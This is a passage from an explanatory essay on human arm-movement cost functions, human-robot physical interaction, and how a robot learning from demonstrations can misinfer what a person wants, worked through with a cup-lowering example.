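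Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, got around this by removing the marked target. They seated 20 people in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, with a splint on the wrist so that only the shoulder and elbow could turn. Participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, without being told where on the bar to aim. They did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, which gave 2,000 reaches.

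When the end point is free, each cost function predicts where the hand will land as well as how it gets there. For a given duration, the minimum hand jerk grows with the square of the distance, so minimising it moves the hand along the shortest straight path to the bar. Minimising the jerk or acceleration of the joint angles turns the shoulder and elbow in fixed proportion, which can bring the hand to a higher or lower point. Minimising torque makes the arm rely on gravity as much as possible. These predictions differ enough to be tested against how people move.

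People often didn't take the shortest path. The average direction of the reach ranged from 35 degrees below the horizontal to 50 degrees above it, depending on the starting posture. All but two participants were fairly consistent about where they touched the bar.

The reaches lasted about 0.7 seconds, and their speed curves were bell-shaped. For each starting posture, peak speed averaged 1.8 to 2.1 times the mean speed, close to the ratio in a minimum-jerk motion. But people spent only 42% of the time speeding up, compared with half in a minimum-jerk motion.

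To find which costs would explain the reaches, Berret and colleagues solved a problem much like inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that each person's average path minimised some weighted sum of eight costs. These were the costs in the table, with joint acceleration and joint jerk counted separately and endpoint variance left out because their model had no random noise. One program computed the best motion of a simulated two-jointed arm from each of the five postures for a given set of weights. Another compared these motions with the person's and adjusted the weights to improve the match.

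On average, mechanical energy made up about 40% of the resulting cost and joint smoothness about 35%. For 15 of the 20 people, the other costs were marginal. Torque change and effort contributed almost nothing for anyone. The method detected no sign of energy saving in the two participants who kept changing where they touched the bar, which makes sense because moving along the bar wastes energy.

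A weighted sum of eight cost functions should fit at least as well as any one of them, because the other weights can be set to zero. Berret and colleagues therefore also tested the same fixed mix of energy and joint acceleration on every participant. The mix best matched the shape and position of the paths overall, but joint smoothness alone predicted the end point more accurately, to within about 5 centimetres on average, compared with 8 for the mix, 11 for energy and 23 for effort.

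The mix of joint smoothness and energy was better at predicting how the paths curved. From two of the postures, people's hands moved almost straight or in a slight upward arc. Joint smoothness alone predicted a strong bend the other way, and energy alone predicted too large an arc. The mix predicted paths close to the real ones.

The researchers chose the proportions of the mix from the same reaches they then tested it on, so the comparison somewhat favours the mix. In *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020) repeated the bar task in simulation with an arm driven by six muscles, and a combination of costs again gave the best predictions. Their result makes it less likely that the finding depends on the simplified arm, but it adds no new evidence about people, because they compared their simulations with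 reaches that Berret and colleagues had already published.

### Does the brain compute a cost?

None of this proves that the brain calculates jerk or energy and searches for the minimum. Berret and colleagues warn that a theory in which the brain can combine any costs for each task could explain almost every result, and so might be impossible to refute. They tried to limit this freedom by using only costs with a plausible purpose in the body, such as saving energy or protecting the joints.

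The Kinematic Theory offers another explanation of bell-shaped speed, in which nothing is minimised. According to the theory, a command from the brain passes through a long series of nerve and muscle systems, each adding a delay in proportion to the one before. The hand's speed then approaches a lognormal curve, a lopsided bell with its peak before the halfway point. Assila and colleagues report that studies with more than 11,000 participants support the theory's predictions, so the speed curve of a fast reach may come from how the body transmits commands.

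They also looked for a cost that would produce the same lopsided curve. Penalties on speed and jerk favour slow movement, while minimising time alone leads to bang-bang control, with full acceleration followed by full braking. Their formula combines all three concerns:

∫ (k v² + j²) t² dt,

where v is speed, j is jerk and k sets the balance between them. Because of the factor t², the same speed or jerk costs more later in the movement. The best motion therefore covers much of the distance early and takes longer to slow down.

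In a test on 29 fast arm extensions, the computed speed curve matched the measurements as closely as a lognormal curve did. But all 29 came from one participant, and in simulations the formula made the arm start too quickly. Even if the match is also found in more people, it would show only that two very different theories can describe the same movement.

An engineer can use a fitted cost function to predict human motion without knowing which theory is right. But its predictions may fail under conditions different from those it was fitted to, because the mixture of costs that fits people best can change with the task.

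Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, found such a change when they attached a weight to people's forearms. Participants pointed to any spot they liked on a horizontal surface, at slow, normal and fast speeds. With the weight, or at higher speeds, they pointed slightly closer to their bodies and made more use of interaction torque, the turning force that one moving part of the arm exerts on another. To reproduce these changes, Vu and colleagues had to put less emphasis on minimising quantities based purely on motion and more on minimising forces and energy.

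### Moving with a robot in the hand

Someone guiding a robot arm has to move its mass and overcome its friction, even if the motors cancel out its weight. The forearm-weight experiment suggests that this added load could alter the person's motion, though a weight strapped to the arm differs from a machine held in the hand.

In *Velocity-Curvature Patterns Limit Human–Robot Physical Interaction* (Maurice, Huber and colleagues, 2018), participants held the end of a robot arm while it traced an ellipse, and tried to follow it with as little force as possible. The robot either slowed down in the curves, as people do, or moved in a way people don't, such as at constant speed.

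People exerted significantly less force when the robot's speed followed the human pattern. With long practice and extra feedback, they learned to exert less force on the other motions, but never less than on the human motion. Dagmar Sternad, one of the researchers, explained in Northeastern University's *Making moves* (2017) that people resisted where the constant-speed robot went too fast or too slow. Sternad said this could cause problems if a person and a robot were lifting a table together.

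Another possible explanation for the improvement with practice was that participants loosened their grip. In a larger follow-up, *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by fitting the handle with a sensor that sounded a buzzer when the grip became too weak. Their 59 participants followed a robot around an ellipse 30 centimetres long and 10 wide, at three seconds a lap. The robot was stiff enough that pushing it hardly changed its path.

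The speed followed the rule v = K r^β, where K sets the overall pace and r is the radius of the curve at that point, which is smaller in tighter bends. In human movement, β is about 1/3. The radius of this ellipse is 45 centimetres at the flattest points and about 1.7 centimetres at the sharpest, a ratio of 27. With β at 1/3, people would move about three times as fast along the flat sides as around the ends. The researchers compared this pattern with constant speed (β = 0) and with an exaggerated pattern (β = 2/3), in which the robot moved nine times as fast along the sides as around the ends.

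In the first experiment, 18 blindfolded people followed all three patterns. They typically exerted about 1 to 2 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 to 200 grams, even though they were trying to exert no force. The force was lowest with the human pattern. Whether the robot went clockwise or anticlockwise round the ellipse made little difference overall. People tended to hold the robot back where it turned faster than in the human pattern, and to push it forward where it turned more slowly.

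In the second experiment, 41 other people each practised one pattern for three days, for a total of 1,440 laps per person. Some groups saw a dot on a screen that turned green when they exerted little force and red when they exerted a lot. By the third day, people who received this feedback exerted less force on the constant and exaggerated patterns. People who did not receive it showed no significant improvement on any pattern.

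These forces don't have to reflect what people prefer. An arm has mass, so it resists changes in speed and direction even if its owner is happy to follow the robot. To measure this effect, Edraki and colleagues attached a 3-kilogram weight to the robot in place of a person. In a small check, two people's forces resembled those of the weight when the robot moved in either of the unnatural ways, but not when it moved in the human way. The participants may have found it harder to predict the unnatural motions and compensate for their arms' inertia.

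In a demonstration the roles are reversed, with the person leading and the robot following. The ellipse experiments show that people keep their usual way of moving when they hold a robot, and that feeling the force in their hand isn't enough for them to learn another. The experiments don't show how people lower a cup. The relation between speed and curvature also doesn't predict the speed of a straight descent, which has no bends to slow down for.

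### The costs that a demonstrator adds

A person who guides a robot therefore probably keeps two kinds of quantities low at once. Some come from the task, such as the height of the cup, while others come from the person's body and would be present in any task. The formula for the cup experiment included only the first kind, apart from an efficiency feature based on squared speed.

Squared speed is a poor substitute for the measures that fit human reaches, because minimising it produces a constant speed with an abrupt start and stop. A minimum-jerk descent over the same distance and time has about 43% more total squared speed than this constant-speed motion. So even a formula that combined the table and efficiency features would not reproduce the gentle start and finish of a human reach.

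A small calculation shows how much difference the missing cost can make. Suppose a person lowering the cup minimises

∫ (λh + ½j²) dt,

where λ is how much they care about height relative to jerk. As long as the cup reaches the table only at the end, the best motion is the minimum-jerk curve minus (λT⁶/720) τ³(1 − τ)³. A larger λ makes the cup descend earlier, but the start and finish stay smooth.

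With a 0.6-metre shelf and ten time steps, the largest λ for which the cup lands only at the end is 0.00432. To the nearest centimetre, the heights are then 0.6, 0.59, 0.54, 0.45, 0.33, 0.21, 0.11, 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0 metres. The speed curve is still bell-shaped, but it peaks 40% of the way through the movement instead of halfway.

| Motion | Sum of heights |
|---|---|
| Person who minimises only jerk | 3.3 |
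| Person who minimises jerk and height, λ = 0.00432 | 2.9 |
| Abrupt drop | 0.6 |

The second person wants the cup near the table, and their motion is the best one for what they care about. But judged by the table formula, it looks much more like the motion of someone who ignores the table than like the formula's optimum.

A preference for smooth movement alone explains a gradual descent better in a quick demonstration than in a slow one. Given twenty steps instead of ten, the same person would still lower the cup to the table in the first ten and then keep it there. To spread the descent over all twenty steps, they would have to care at least 64 times as much about jerk relative to height.

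## Whether the formula or the demonstration is mistaken

Someone who dislikes jerk and wants the cup low makes no mistake by lowering it gradually. If the participants in the cup study were like that, the table formula is mistaken because it omits something they cared about. But their demonstrations could also have come from people who wanted to lower the cup immediately but couldn't, or who took "close to the table" to mean something else. Bobu and colleagues touch on all three possibilities in their discussion of the table task but don't test them.

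### Three explanations of the gradual descent

Carrying coffee gives people a reason to avoid the very fastest drops, but not to spread the descent over the whole motion. To lower a cup 60 centimetres and bring it to rest in half a second, an arm has to accelerate downwards at almost the rate of free fall, which would make the coffee nearly weightless. If the descent takes a full second, a quarter of that acceleration is enough.

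People may also care about criteria that researchers didn't give them, as Bobu and colleagues point out in the companion study *LESS is More*. In the cup study, the path to the goal passed over a laptop, so anyone worried about the laptop had a reason to keep the cup high until it was past, even when told to keep it near the table.

People tend to choose smooth motion even when they are only watching it. Hirose and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, showed 22 people pairs of animations in which a robot hand closed its index finger towards its thumb, and asked which looked more natural. The nine versions ranged from minimum jerk to very shaky, and people generally judged the smoother ones more natural. However, a version about as jerky as real finger movements did at least as well as minimum jerk, and the preference for slight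 roughness was clearer when nine other people viewed the hand in virtual reality. The viewers weren't moving anything heavy, so effort can't explain their choices. But a fast descent needn't be shaky like the finger, and a motion that looks natural isn't necessarily the one people want.

The case that people can't do otherwise rests on the idea of a choice set, which Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) define in *I Know What You Meant* as all the trajectories a particular person is able to show the robot. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. This person's best attempt still spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that compares the attempt with everything the arm could do will conclude that the person wanted to spill the coffee, although every other motion the person could have shown would have spilled more.

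The same reasoning could make the gradual descent a perfect demonstration. If a person can lower the arm by only 6 centimetres per time step without losing control, no motion available to them has a smaller sum of heights. Precision may be a greater difficulty than speed. In the immediate descent, the cup must stay just above the table for most of the motion while the person steers seven joints and avoids the laptop. The gradual descent requires that precision only at the end. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes robots with many joints as often too difficult to operate by hand.

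Still, the evidence that this happened in the cup study is weak. The arm supported its own weight, the participants had practised, and most of them managed the laptop task with the same arm, although that task allowed many more paths. The arm was much harder to control in Jonnavittula and Losey's experiment. Ten students steered a seven-jointed arm with a joystick that moved in only two directions. In one task the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion, and in another the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. The experiment is good evidence that people can be unable to show what they want, but it doesn't establish that this happens when they guide an arm by hand.

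The remaining possibility is that people understood the instruction differently from the designer. Nobody can follow it literally at the start, because the cup is on a shelf. The formula handles this by minimizing the total height. A person might instead think of how they would normally carry a cup, and take the instruction to mean that they shouldn't lift the cup or carry it across at shelf height. The gradual descent follows the instruction as this person understood it, and keeps the cup much lower overall than the late drop.

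Bobu and colleagues tried to prevent such differences in their experiment on physical corrections, in which people pushed the arm while it was moving. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's faulty motion and then the motion to teach it, because people may have their own preferences about how to perform a task. They report no such preview for the demonstrations.

These explanations can all be partly true, and different participants may have had different reasons. But each predicts something different about what people would do next.

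| Why people lower the cup gradually | Motion they would choose for the robot | Their demonstration after more practice | Their demonstration after seeing the immediate descent as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want a gradual descent | Gradual | Little change | Immediate, but only because they were told to |
| They can't manage the immediate descent | Immediate | Closer to immediate | Little change until they have practised |
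| They read the instruction differently | Either, until someone explains that every moment spent high up counts | Little change | Immediate |

Giving people more time would also help. With twenty time steps instead of ten, a person limited to 6 centimetres per step would reach the table halfway through and stay there, as would the person in the earlier calculation who trades jerk against height. Someone who thinks the instruction means "come down on the way" would instead spread the descent over all twenty steps.

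### What the risk of a slip implies

An engineer could write the companion study's reason for a low hand, that the mug might slip and break, as an expected damage:

Σₜ pₜ · D(hₜ),

where pₜ is the chance that the mug slips at waypoint t, and D(h) is the damage done by a fall from height h. (A mug can slip only once, but this hardly matters if the chances are small.) The sum of heights assumes a constant chance of slipping and damage in proportion to height.

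Damage is probably not proportional to height, since a mug either breaks or survives. Suppose it breaks whenever it falls more than 20 centimetres. The expected damage then depends on the number of waypoints above that height, which is two in the drop limited to 0.2 metres per step, seven in the gradual descent and ten in the late drop. The ranking is the same as for the sum of heights. As with the other penalties on height, the exact measure of damage hardly matters, provided that slips are equally likely at every moment and a higher fall is never less harmful. On these assumptions, the formula is right, given its purpose, to reward coming down early, and the participants left the mug at risk for longer than necessary.

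The assumption about slips matters more. Suppose the chance of a slip is p in each ordinary time step, and a sharp start adds a further chance q while the mug is still at shelf height. If damage is again proportional to height, the expected damage is 1.2p + 0.6q for the speed-limited drop and 3.3p for the gradual descent, provided the gradual descent starts gently enough to add no risk. The gradual descent is then safer whenever q is more than 3.5 times p. A gripper that has closed firmly on a mug may almost never let go while it moves steadily, so nearly all the risk would come from sudden movements. The formula would then serve its purpose poorly. Bobu and colleagues report no measurements of when the mug was likely to slip, so p and q are unknown.

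Even a large q doesn't justify spreading the descent over the whole motion. If a smooth, S-shaped descent reaches the table after five of the ten steps, its heights sum to 1.8. Its peak acceleration is four times that of the same curve stretched over ten steps, but it doesn't start suddenly. For many values of p and q, this compromise would be safer than either the optimiser's motion or the participants'.

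Some people may not have had this purpose in mind. The paper on the cup study gives no reason for staying near the table, so the participants may not have heard one. And people who hear that a mug might break may just move more carefully, which to most of them probably means more slowly.

### Getting used to an optimiser's motion

An immediate descent might seem unnatural only because few people have seen a robot arm do it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, studied whether people come to expect a robot's way of moving after watching it. They call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects, and natural if it is predictable without prior exposure.

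They used HERB, a robot with two seven-jointed arms, which reached for a bottle on a table. The planner CHOMP computed the motions by keeping this cost low:

∫ ‖ξ′(t)‖² dt + λ C_obs,

where ξ′ is the list of joint speeds, C_obs penalises closeness to obstacles, and λ sets the balance between them. For a second set of motions, the researchers gave the joints different weights, so that moving the wrist cost more and moving the shoulder cost less. The robot then used its shoulder more and its wrist less, which is contrary to how people reach.

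Twenty-five people took part online in the experiment with the ordinary motions. In each of six test situations, they looked at a picture of the robot and the bottle, imagined how the arm would move, and described it. They then watched three videos, one of which showed the robot's actual motion, and chose the one that matched their expectation, or none. Any two of the motions differed by at least 20 centimetres in the position of the hand or the elbow, so that people weren't judging trivial differences.

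Next, the participants were told to try to learn how the robot moves, and they watched 13 examples of its actual motion with the bottle in different places. Then they took the test again, without having been told which of their earlier answers were right. Another 24 people went through the same procedure with the reweighted motions.

| Motion | Correct before exposure | Correct after exposure |
|---|---|---|
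| Ordinary weights | 62% | 77% |
| Reweighted joints | 34% | 48% |

Guessing among the three videos would give 33%, so people had no useful expectation of the reweighted motion at first. After 13 examples, they still recognised it less often than others had recognised the ordinary motion with no examples. In tests that included the ordinary motion as a wrong answer, people chose it 48% of the time even after exposure. They chose the motion they had just been watching only 43% of the time, up from 29%.

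More examples of the reweighted motion didn't help. Dragan and Srinivasa gave separate groups 13, 21 or 29 examples, and the group with 29 did worst. They suggest that this group may have formed a more general but less accurate idea of how the robot moves, and warn that the drop may be due to chance. With the ordinary motion, accuracy reached 84% for bottle positions that had appeared among the examples, but didn't improve for unseen positions at the edge of the task. Taking the test beforehand may also have shown participants what to look for, in which case exposure without a test beforehand would achieve less.

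The same optimiser produced both kinds of motion, using formulas that differed only in the weights on the joints, yet one kind was fairly natural and the other wasn't. After watching the ordinary motions, people rated their agreement that the motions made sense at 6.56 out of 7 on average. So a motion can be optimal and natural, and the cup's immediate descent looks odd because of the particular formula it optimises. The study also gives engineers little reason to keep an odd formula in the hope that people will adjust to it.

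But people can expect a motion without wanting it. A person can learn that a robot always lowers the cup immediately and still wish it wouldn't. The videos also differed in the route the arm took, whereas the immediate descent is strange largely because of its timing.

In a further experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and half of them stood too close to be safe. Yet their stated comfort with the robot hardly changed, perhaps because it was already near the top of the scale.

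### When people want something other than what they show

Even when a demonstration is easy to give, it may not show what the person wants from a machine. Driving is a good way to study this because drivers have had years of practice. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people want a self-driving car to drive the way they do.

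Fifteen students drove a simulated 9.6-mile route. At a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulator repeated parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive style. They weren't told that one style was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that they wouldn't recognise their own drives. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

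Overall, people preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style different from their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. But the difference in defensiveness was significant on only two tasks, and on another, where people had driven very cautiously, the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving.

Most people believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style, and the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, watching their own driving, complained that it left more room than they would have left. Basu and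 colleagues conclude that people can drive as they usually do but can't demonstrate how they want to be driven.

Their simulator was a projection screen that gave no sensation of movement, and participants could only choose among four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. A later study with better equipment, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It used a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness. The computer controlled the speed, so the recordings of people's driving captured only their steering.

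| Steering style | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Passive, based on cautious drivers | 8.34 |
| Fixed to the centre of the lane | 7.94 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 6.96 |
| Sporty | 5.73 |

Of the driving styles in the two studies, the lane-centre style is closest to an engineer's formula, because it minimises the car's distance from the middle of the lane. People seldom drive like this on real roads, since they cut curves and move away from oncoming trucks. Yet participants rated it more reliable than a replay of their own steering, at 4.16 against 3.74 out of 5. They had limited practice with the simulator, however, so they may have steered worse in it than they would in a real car.

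In other tasks, people prefer motion based on human examples. *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations* (Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways for a robot to hold out an object to someone. Participants preferred the hand-overs based on people's examples on several criteria, while those from a planner with a model of the human body were easier to reach. As with the cup, the planner did better on the quantity it was designed to improve, but here the researchers also asked people what they preferred.

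None of these studies predicts which motion people would choose in the cup task. The driving studies suggest that people prefer a machine to be more cautious than they are when they are in control. With a cup of coffee, though, caution might mean either lowering it slowly to avoid a spill or getting it down early in case it slips.

### A test for the cup

The missing experiment would be simple to add to the original set-up. Participants would watch the robot carry the cup along both paths on its own, at speeds safe for people nearby. They would then say which motion follows the instruction better and which one they would want the robot to use. Someone who answers "immediate" to the first question and "gradual" to the second has understood the formula and rejects its result.

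Showing people motions would be better than asking them to describe what they like. According to *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), most drivers don't know which settings they would prefer in an automated car. Showing only the two extremes would have the same weakness as the four driving styles, because people might choose the gradual descent as the better of two poor options. Hirose and colleagues avoided this by comparing every version with every other. For the cup, five descents lasting 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 time steps would make ten pairs, or 20 comparisons if each pair appeared in both orders. The results would show roughly how fast people want the descent to be.

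Researchers could give every participant the same instruction but explain to only half of them that the mug might slip at any moment. If the explanation alone made people choose faster descents, many people had probably misread the instruction when they heard it without the explanation. If it made no difference, they either wanted the gradual descent for another reason or didn't believe that a steady grip was likely to fail.

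Participants would then practise the immediate descent for several days. They would need to see their sum of heights after each attempt, because people in the experiments with the ellipse-tracing robot improved on unnatural motions only with such feedback. Afterwards they would give new demonstrations under the original instruction and repeat the comparisons. People who had been unable to show what they wanted should now come down earlier, while people who want a gradual descent should return to it even though they have mastered the alternative. A control group could watch the robot without practising, to separate the effect of skill from that of getting used to the motion.

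Twelve participants would probably be too few. If people chose at random, a split of nine to three or wider would still occur about 15% of the time. With 24 people, a split of 18 to six or wider would occur about 2% of the time. Researchers could also use a larger group to see whether people divide into types. If some want a gradual descent and others only need practice, then pooling their demonstrations, as Bobu and colleagues did, would mix evidence that the formula is wrong with evidence that the demonstrations are wrong.

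## What the gap does to a robot that learns from demonstrations

A learning program receives a recording of the gradual descent but not the person's reasons for it. The cup example with ten time steps is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows that the program can mistake a person who wants the cup near the table for someone who doesn't care about the table at all.

### One demonstration, three possible motions

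Suppose the abrupt drop, the gradual descent and the late drop are the only possible motions. The program compares two possibilities for what the person wants: a small sum of heights ("table") or a small sum of squared steps ("efficiency").

| Motion | Table cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt drop | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Gradual descent | 3.3 | 0.036 |
| Late drop | 6.0 | 0.36 |

The person shows the gradual descent. According to the Boltzmann model, someone who cares about the table does this with probability

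1 / (1 + exp(2.7β) + exp(−2.7β)),

because the gradual descent costs 2.7 more than the abrupt drop and 2.7 less than the late drop. For someone who cares about efficiency, the probability is

1 / (1 + 2 exp(−0.324β)).

| β | Probability of the gradual descent if the person cares about the table | If the person cares about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.409 |
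| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.927 |

Under the table explanation, the probability of the gradual descent is at most one third, which it reaches only at β = 0, where the person chooses at random. The efficiency explanation fits better as β increases. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would change the values of β but not the outcome of the comparison.

Suppose the program starts by treating both explanations as equally likely, and the nine values of β from the cup study as equally likely too. After the program sees one gradual descent, the probability of "efficiency" rises from 50% to 80%.

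A cost function that combines both features could explain the motion without giving the table zero weight. If the weight on efficiency is more than 8.3 times the weight on the table, the gradual descent has the lowest cost of the three motions. A grid like the one in the cup study has no such combination, because when both weights are nonzero, neither is more than twice the other.

In this example, the program wouldn't detect the error. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when confidence is low under every set of weights, but here confidence is at its maximum under the efficiency weights. Much the same thing happened in the cup study when the program misclassified avoiding the body as avoiding the laptop.

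### The other motions in the set

The table explanation does so badly partly because of the other motions in the set. If the set contains ten slightly different late drops instead of one, the probability of the gradual descent under the table explanation is 0.083 at β = 0 and 0.134 at β = 0.5. The person has moved the same way as before, but the program now has some evidence that they care about the table.

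A simple rule explains the change. As β increases, the logarithm of a demonstration's probability changes at the rate

(average cost that the model predicts at β) − (cost of the demonstration).

At β = 0, the model predicts random choice, so the predicted average cost is the unweighted average over the set. A positive β fits better only if the demonstration has a lower cost than this average. With three motions in the set, the average table cost is 3.3, the same as the gradual descent's, so a positive β fits no better than random choice. With ten late drops in the set, the average is 5.3, and the gradual descent looks like an effort to stay low.

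This may explain why the twelve real table demonstrations, taken together, indicated the table feature. The 1,500 sampled trajectories were generated with random weights, so many were optimized for efficiency or for avoiding the laptop. These probably stayed higher than the paths people took, which would make the demonstrations' values on the table feature lower than average. This is an inference, and checking it would require the average feature values of the sampled trajectories.

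The demonstrations may also have been worse than average on the other two features. A person who pushes an arm by hand speeds up and slows down more than an optimiser does, and a low path towards the table passes closer to the laptop. If this is right, "table" was the only one of the three features that could on its own explain the demonstrations better than random choice, because the program couldn't use negative weights.

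A weak preference for the table in each demonstration would also explain why one was often unclear while twelve were not. In the example with ten late drops, one gradual descent is 1.6 times as likely at β = 0.5 as under random choice. Twelve of them are about 300 times as likely. (The late drops alone don't rule out efficiency, which still gives the gradual descent a probability of 0.70 at β = 10.)

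The companion study, *LESS is More* by Bobu and colleagues, suggests another reason why pooled results can look clear. In a simulated example, demonstrations with few similar alternatives had far more influence on the Boltzmann model than those in crowded regions. The model gave almost no weight to two demonstrations suggesting that the person didn't mind going near one of two obstacles. It happened to reach the right answer, but it would have been wrong with high confidence if those two had been the ones with few similar alternatives. A few unusual participants could therefore have decided the pooled result in the cup study.

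### Motions that the person cannot make

The set may also include motions that the person can't make, as in the joystick example. Suppose the person can't control an abrupt drop and must choose between the gradual descent and the late drop. At β = 1, someone who cares about the table would choose the gradual descent with probability 0.94. A program that includes the abrupt drop in the set would calculate that probability as 0.06.

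Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a program is wrong about which options a person had. They used simulated grids where a route has to reach a goal and may cross lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the program interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. In the median case the error did no harm, because the program's belief about the reward didn't shift enough to change its plan. When the program's set included every route the person could take plus a better one they couldn't, the program tended to become less certain than it should have been.

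The worst results came when the best route was unavailable to the person and the two sets only partly overlapped. The loss could then be ten times the worst loss in the two most similar kinds of error. In the most extreme case, the program treats the person's choice as the worst one possible and learns the opposite of what they want.

In the cup example, suppose the person can choose only between the gradual descent and the late drop, but the program assumes the options were the abrupt drop and the gradual descent. The person picks the gradual descent, which is the lower of their two options but the higher of the two the program considers. If the program allowed negative weights, it would conclude at β = 1 that a wish to keep the cup high explains the choice about fifteen times as well as a wish to keep it low.

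### Random errors and shared habits

More demonstrations help if people make random errors. In a large group who care about the table and follow the Boltzmann model loosely (β = 0.1), about 43% would show the abrupt drop, 33% the gradual descent and 25% the late drop. A single demonstration reveals almost nothing, but across the group the abrupt drop is more common than the late drop, which efficiency can't explain because the two are equally efficient. After 300 demonstrations, the evidence typically favours "table" over random choice by more than 1,000 to 1.

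If everyone shares a habit, more demonstrations can make the result worse. Suppose everyone cares about the table but lowers the cup gradually because that is how they normally move. With the original three motions, the table explanation has a probability of 20% after one demonstration and about 2 in a million after twelve. Averaging the demonstrations would remove small differences between people, such as one lowering the cup slightly early and another slightly late, but the average would still be a gradual descent.

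Bobu and colleagues wrote that extra demonstrations resolved the noise in the table task. Extra demonstrations can average out differences between participants, but they can't remove the gradual descent if most participants shared it. The alternative motions in the sample more likely explain why the shared part of the motion was still evidence that the table mattered.

Recent theory makes the same distinction. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose the conditions under which an expert gives demonstrations, such as the friction or mass of an object. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. They also considered an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, and proved that the loss from using the learned reward is at most, up to a constant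 factor,

(an error that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate) + (the expert's own shortfall).

The second part is how much worse the expert does than the best possible behaviour, measured by the true reward. In their words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." The bound requires that a single reward close to the true one explain the expert's behaviour under all the available conditions, and a habit may not meet this requirement. If the true reward is the plain sum of heights, the gradual descent falls short of the best possible by 2.7, which is not a small mistake.

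Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, even if it isn't optimal. Setting a separate β for each demonstrator doesn't always help. They constructed data on which the error in the reward learned by such a method never falls below a fixed amount, while their own method comes arbitrarily close to a correct reward.

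Their method requires a limit on how far each demonstrator may be from the optimum, and keeps every reward under which all demonstrators are within their limits. For the cup, a limit of 2.7 on the table cost would keep "table" as a candidate despite the gradual descent. It would also keep "efficiency", and someone would have to know the limit in advance.

### A correct inference that leads to an abrupt drop

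Even if the program correctly infers, despite these difficulties, that the person cares about the table, the robot then plans the abrupt drop. This motion scores much better under the learned formula than the demonstrations do, but nobody showed it to the robot and perhaps nobody wants it.

The Boltzmann model used in learning allows for people who minimize the cost only approximately. The robot then plans by minimizing that cost exactly, as if β were infinite, so its motion departs from the demonstrations. The more loosely the demonstrations fit the cost, the further the planned motion may be from any of them.

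Bobu and colleagues propose that an uncertain robot could instead minimise the expected cost under its current belief. In the three-motion example, one gradual descent leaves the robot with a belief of 20% table and 80% efficiency, so it would minimise 0.2 times the sum of heights plus 0.8 times the sum of squared steps. If it can choose any heights, not just those in the three motions, the best are about 0.6, 0.27, 0.07 and 0 metres. Even though the robot is fairly sure the person wants efficiency, it brings the cup down in three steps out of ten.

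They also suggest weighting each cost by the robot's confidence in it. Confidence in "table" is very low after a gradual descent, so this robot would lower the cup almost evenly, starting with a step of 6.3 centimetres. This reproduces the demonstration, but mostly for the sake of efficiency. If the robot then has to carry the cup between two shelves, both 60 centimetres above the table, the cup dips by only 8 millimetres. The robot would have learned almost nothing about a person's wish to keep the cup near the table.

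### Matching the average without matching the motion

A robot can avoid choosing between explanations by simply reproducing the feature totals of the demonstrations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. For the cup, with the table feature alone, the robot needs an average sum of heights of 3.3. It can get this by doing the abrupt drop half the time and the late drop the other half:

(0.6 + 6.0) / 2 = 3.3.

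The match is perfect, so if only the sum of heights matters, the person should be as happy with this robot as with their own demonstrations. But the robot never makes the motion it learned from, because in half its attempts the cup plunges at the start, and in the other half it stays at shelf height until the last step.

The fitted Boltzmann model does something similar. With ten late drops in the set, the best fit for the table explanation is at β = 0.43, where, by the rule above, the model's average cost equals the demonstration's. The model reaches this average by assigning 43% probability to the abrupt drop, 43% to the late drops together, and 14% to the gradual descent. If the robot drew its motions from this model instead of planning the lowest-cost one, it would reproduce the demonstration about one time in seven. With only three motions in the set, the best fit gives each motion a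 probability of one third.

Adding the efficiency feature exposes the mixture, because its average efficiency cost is 0.36, ten times that of the gradual descent. But two features still don't determine a motion. Suppose a person shows the S-shaped descent, with a sum of heights of 3.3 and a sum of squared steps of 0.0496. A robot could instead pass through these heights, in metres:

0.6, 0.49, 0.40, 0.34, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.26, 0.20, 0.11, 0.

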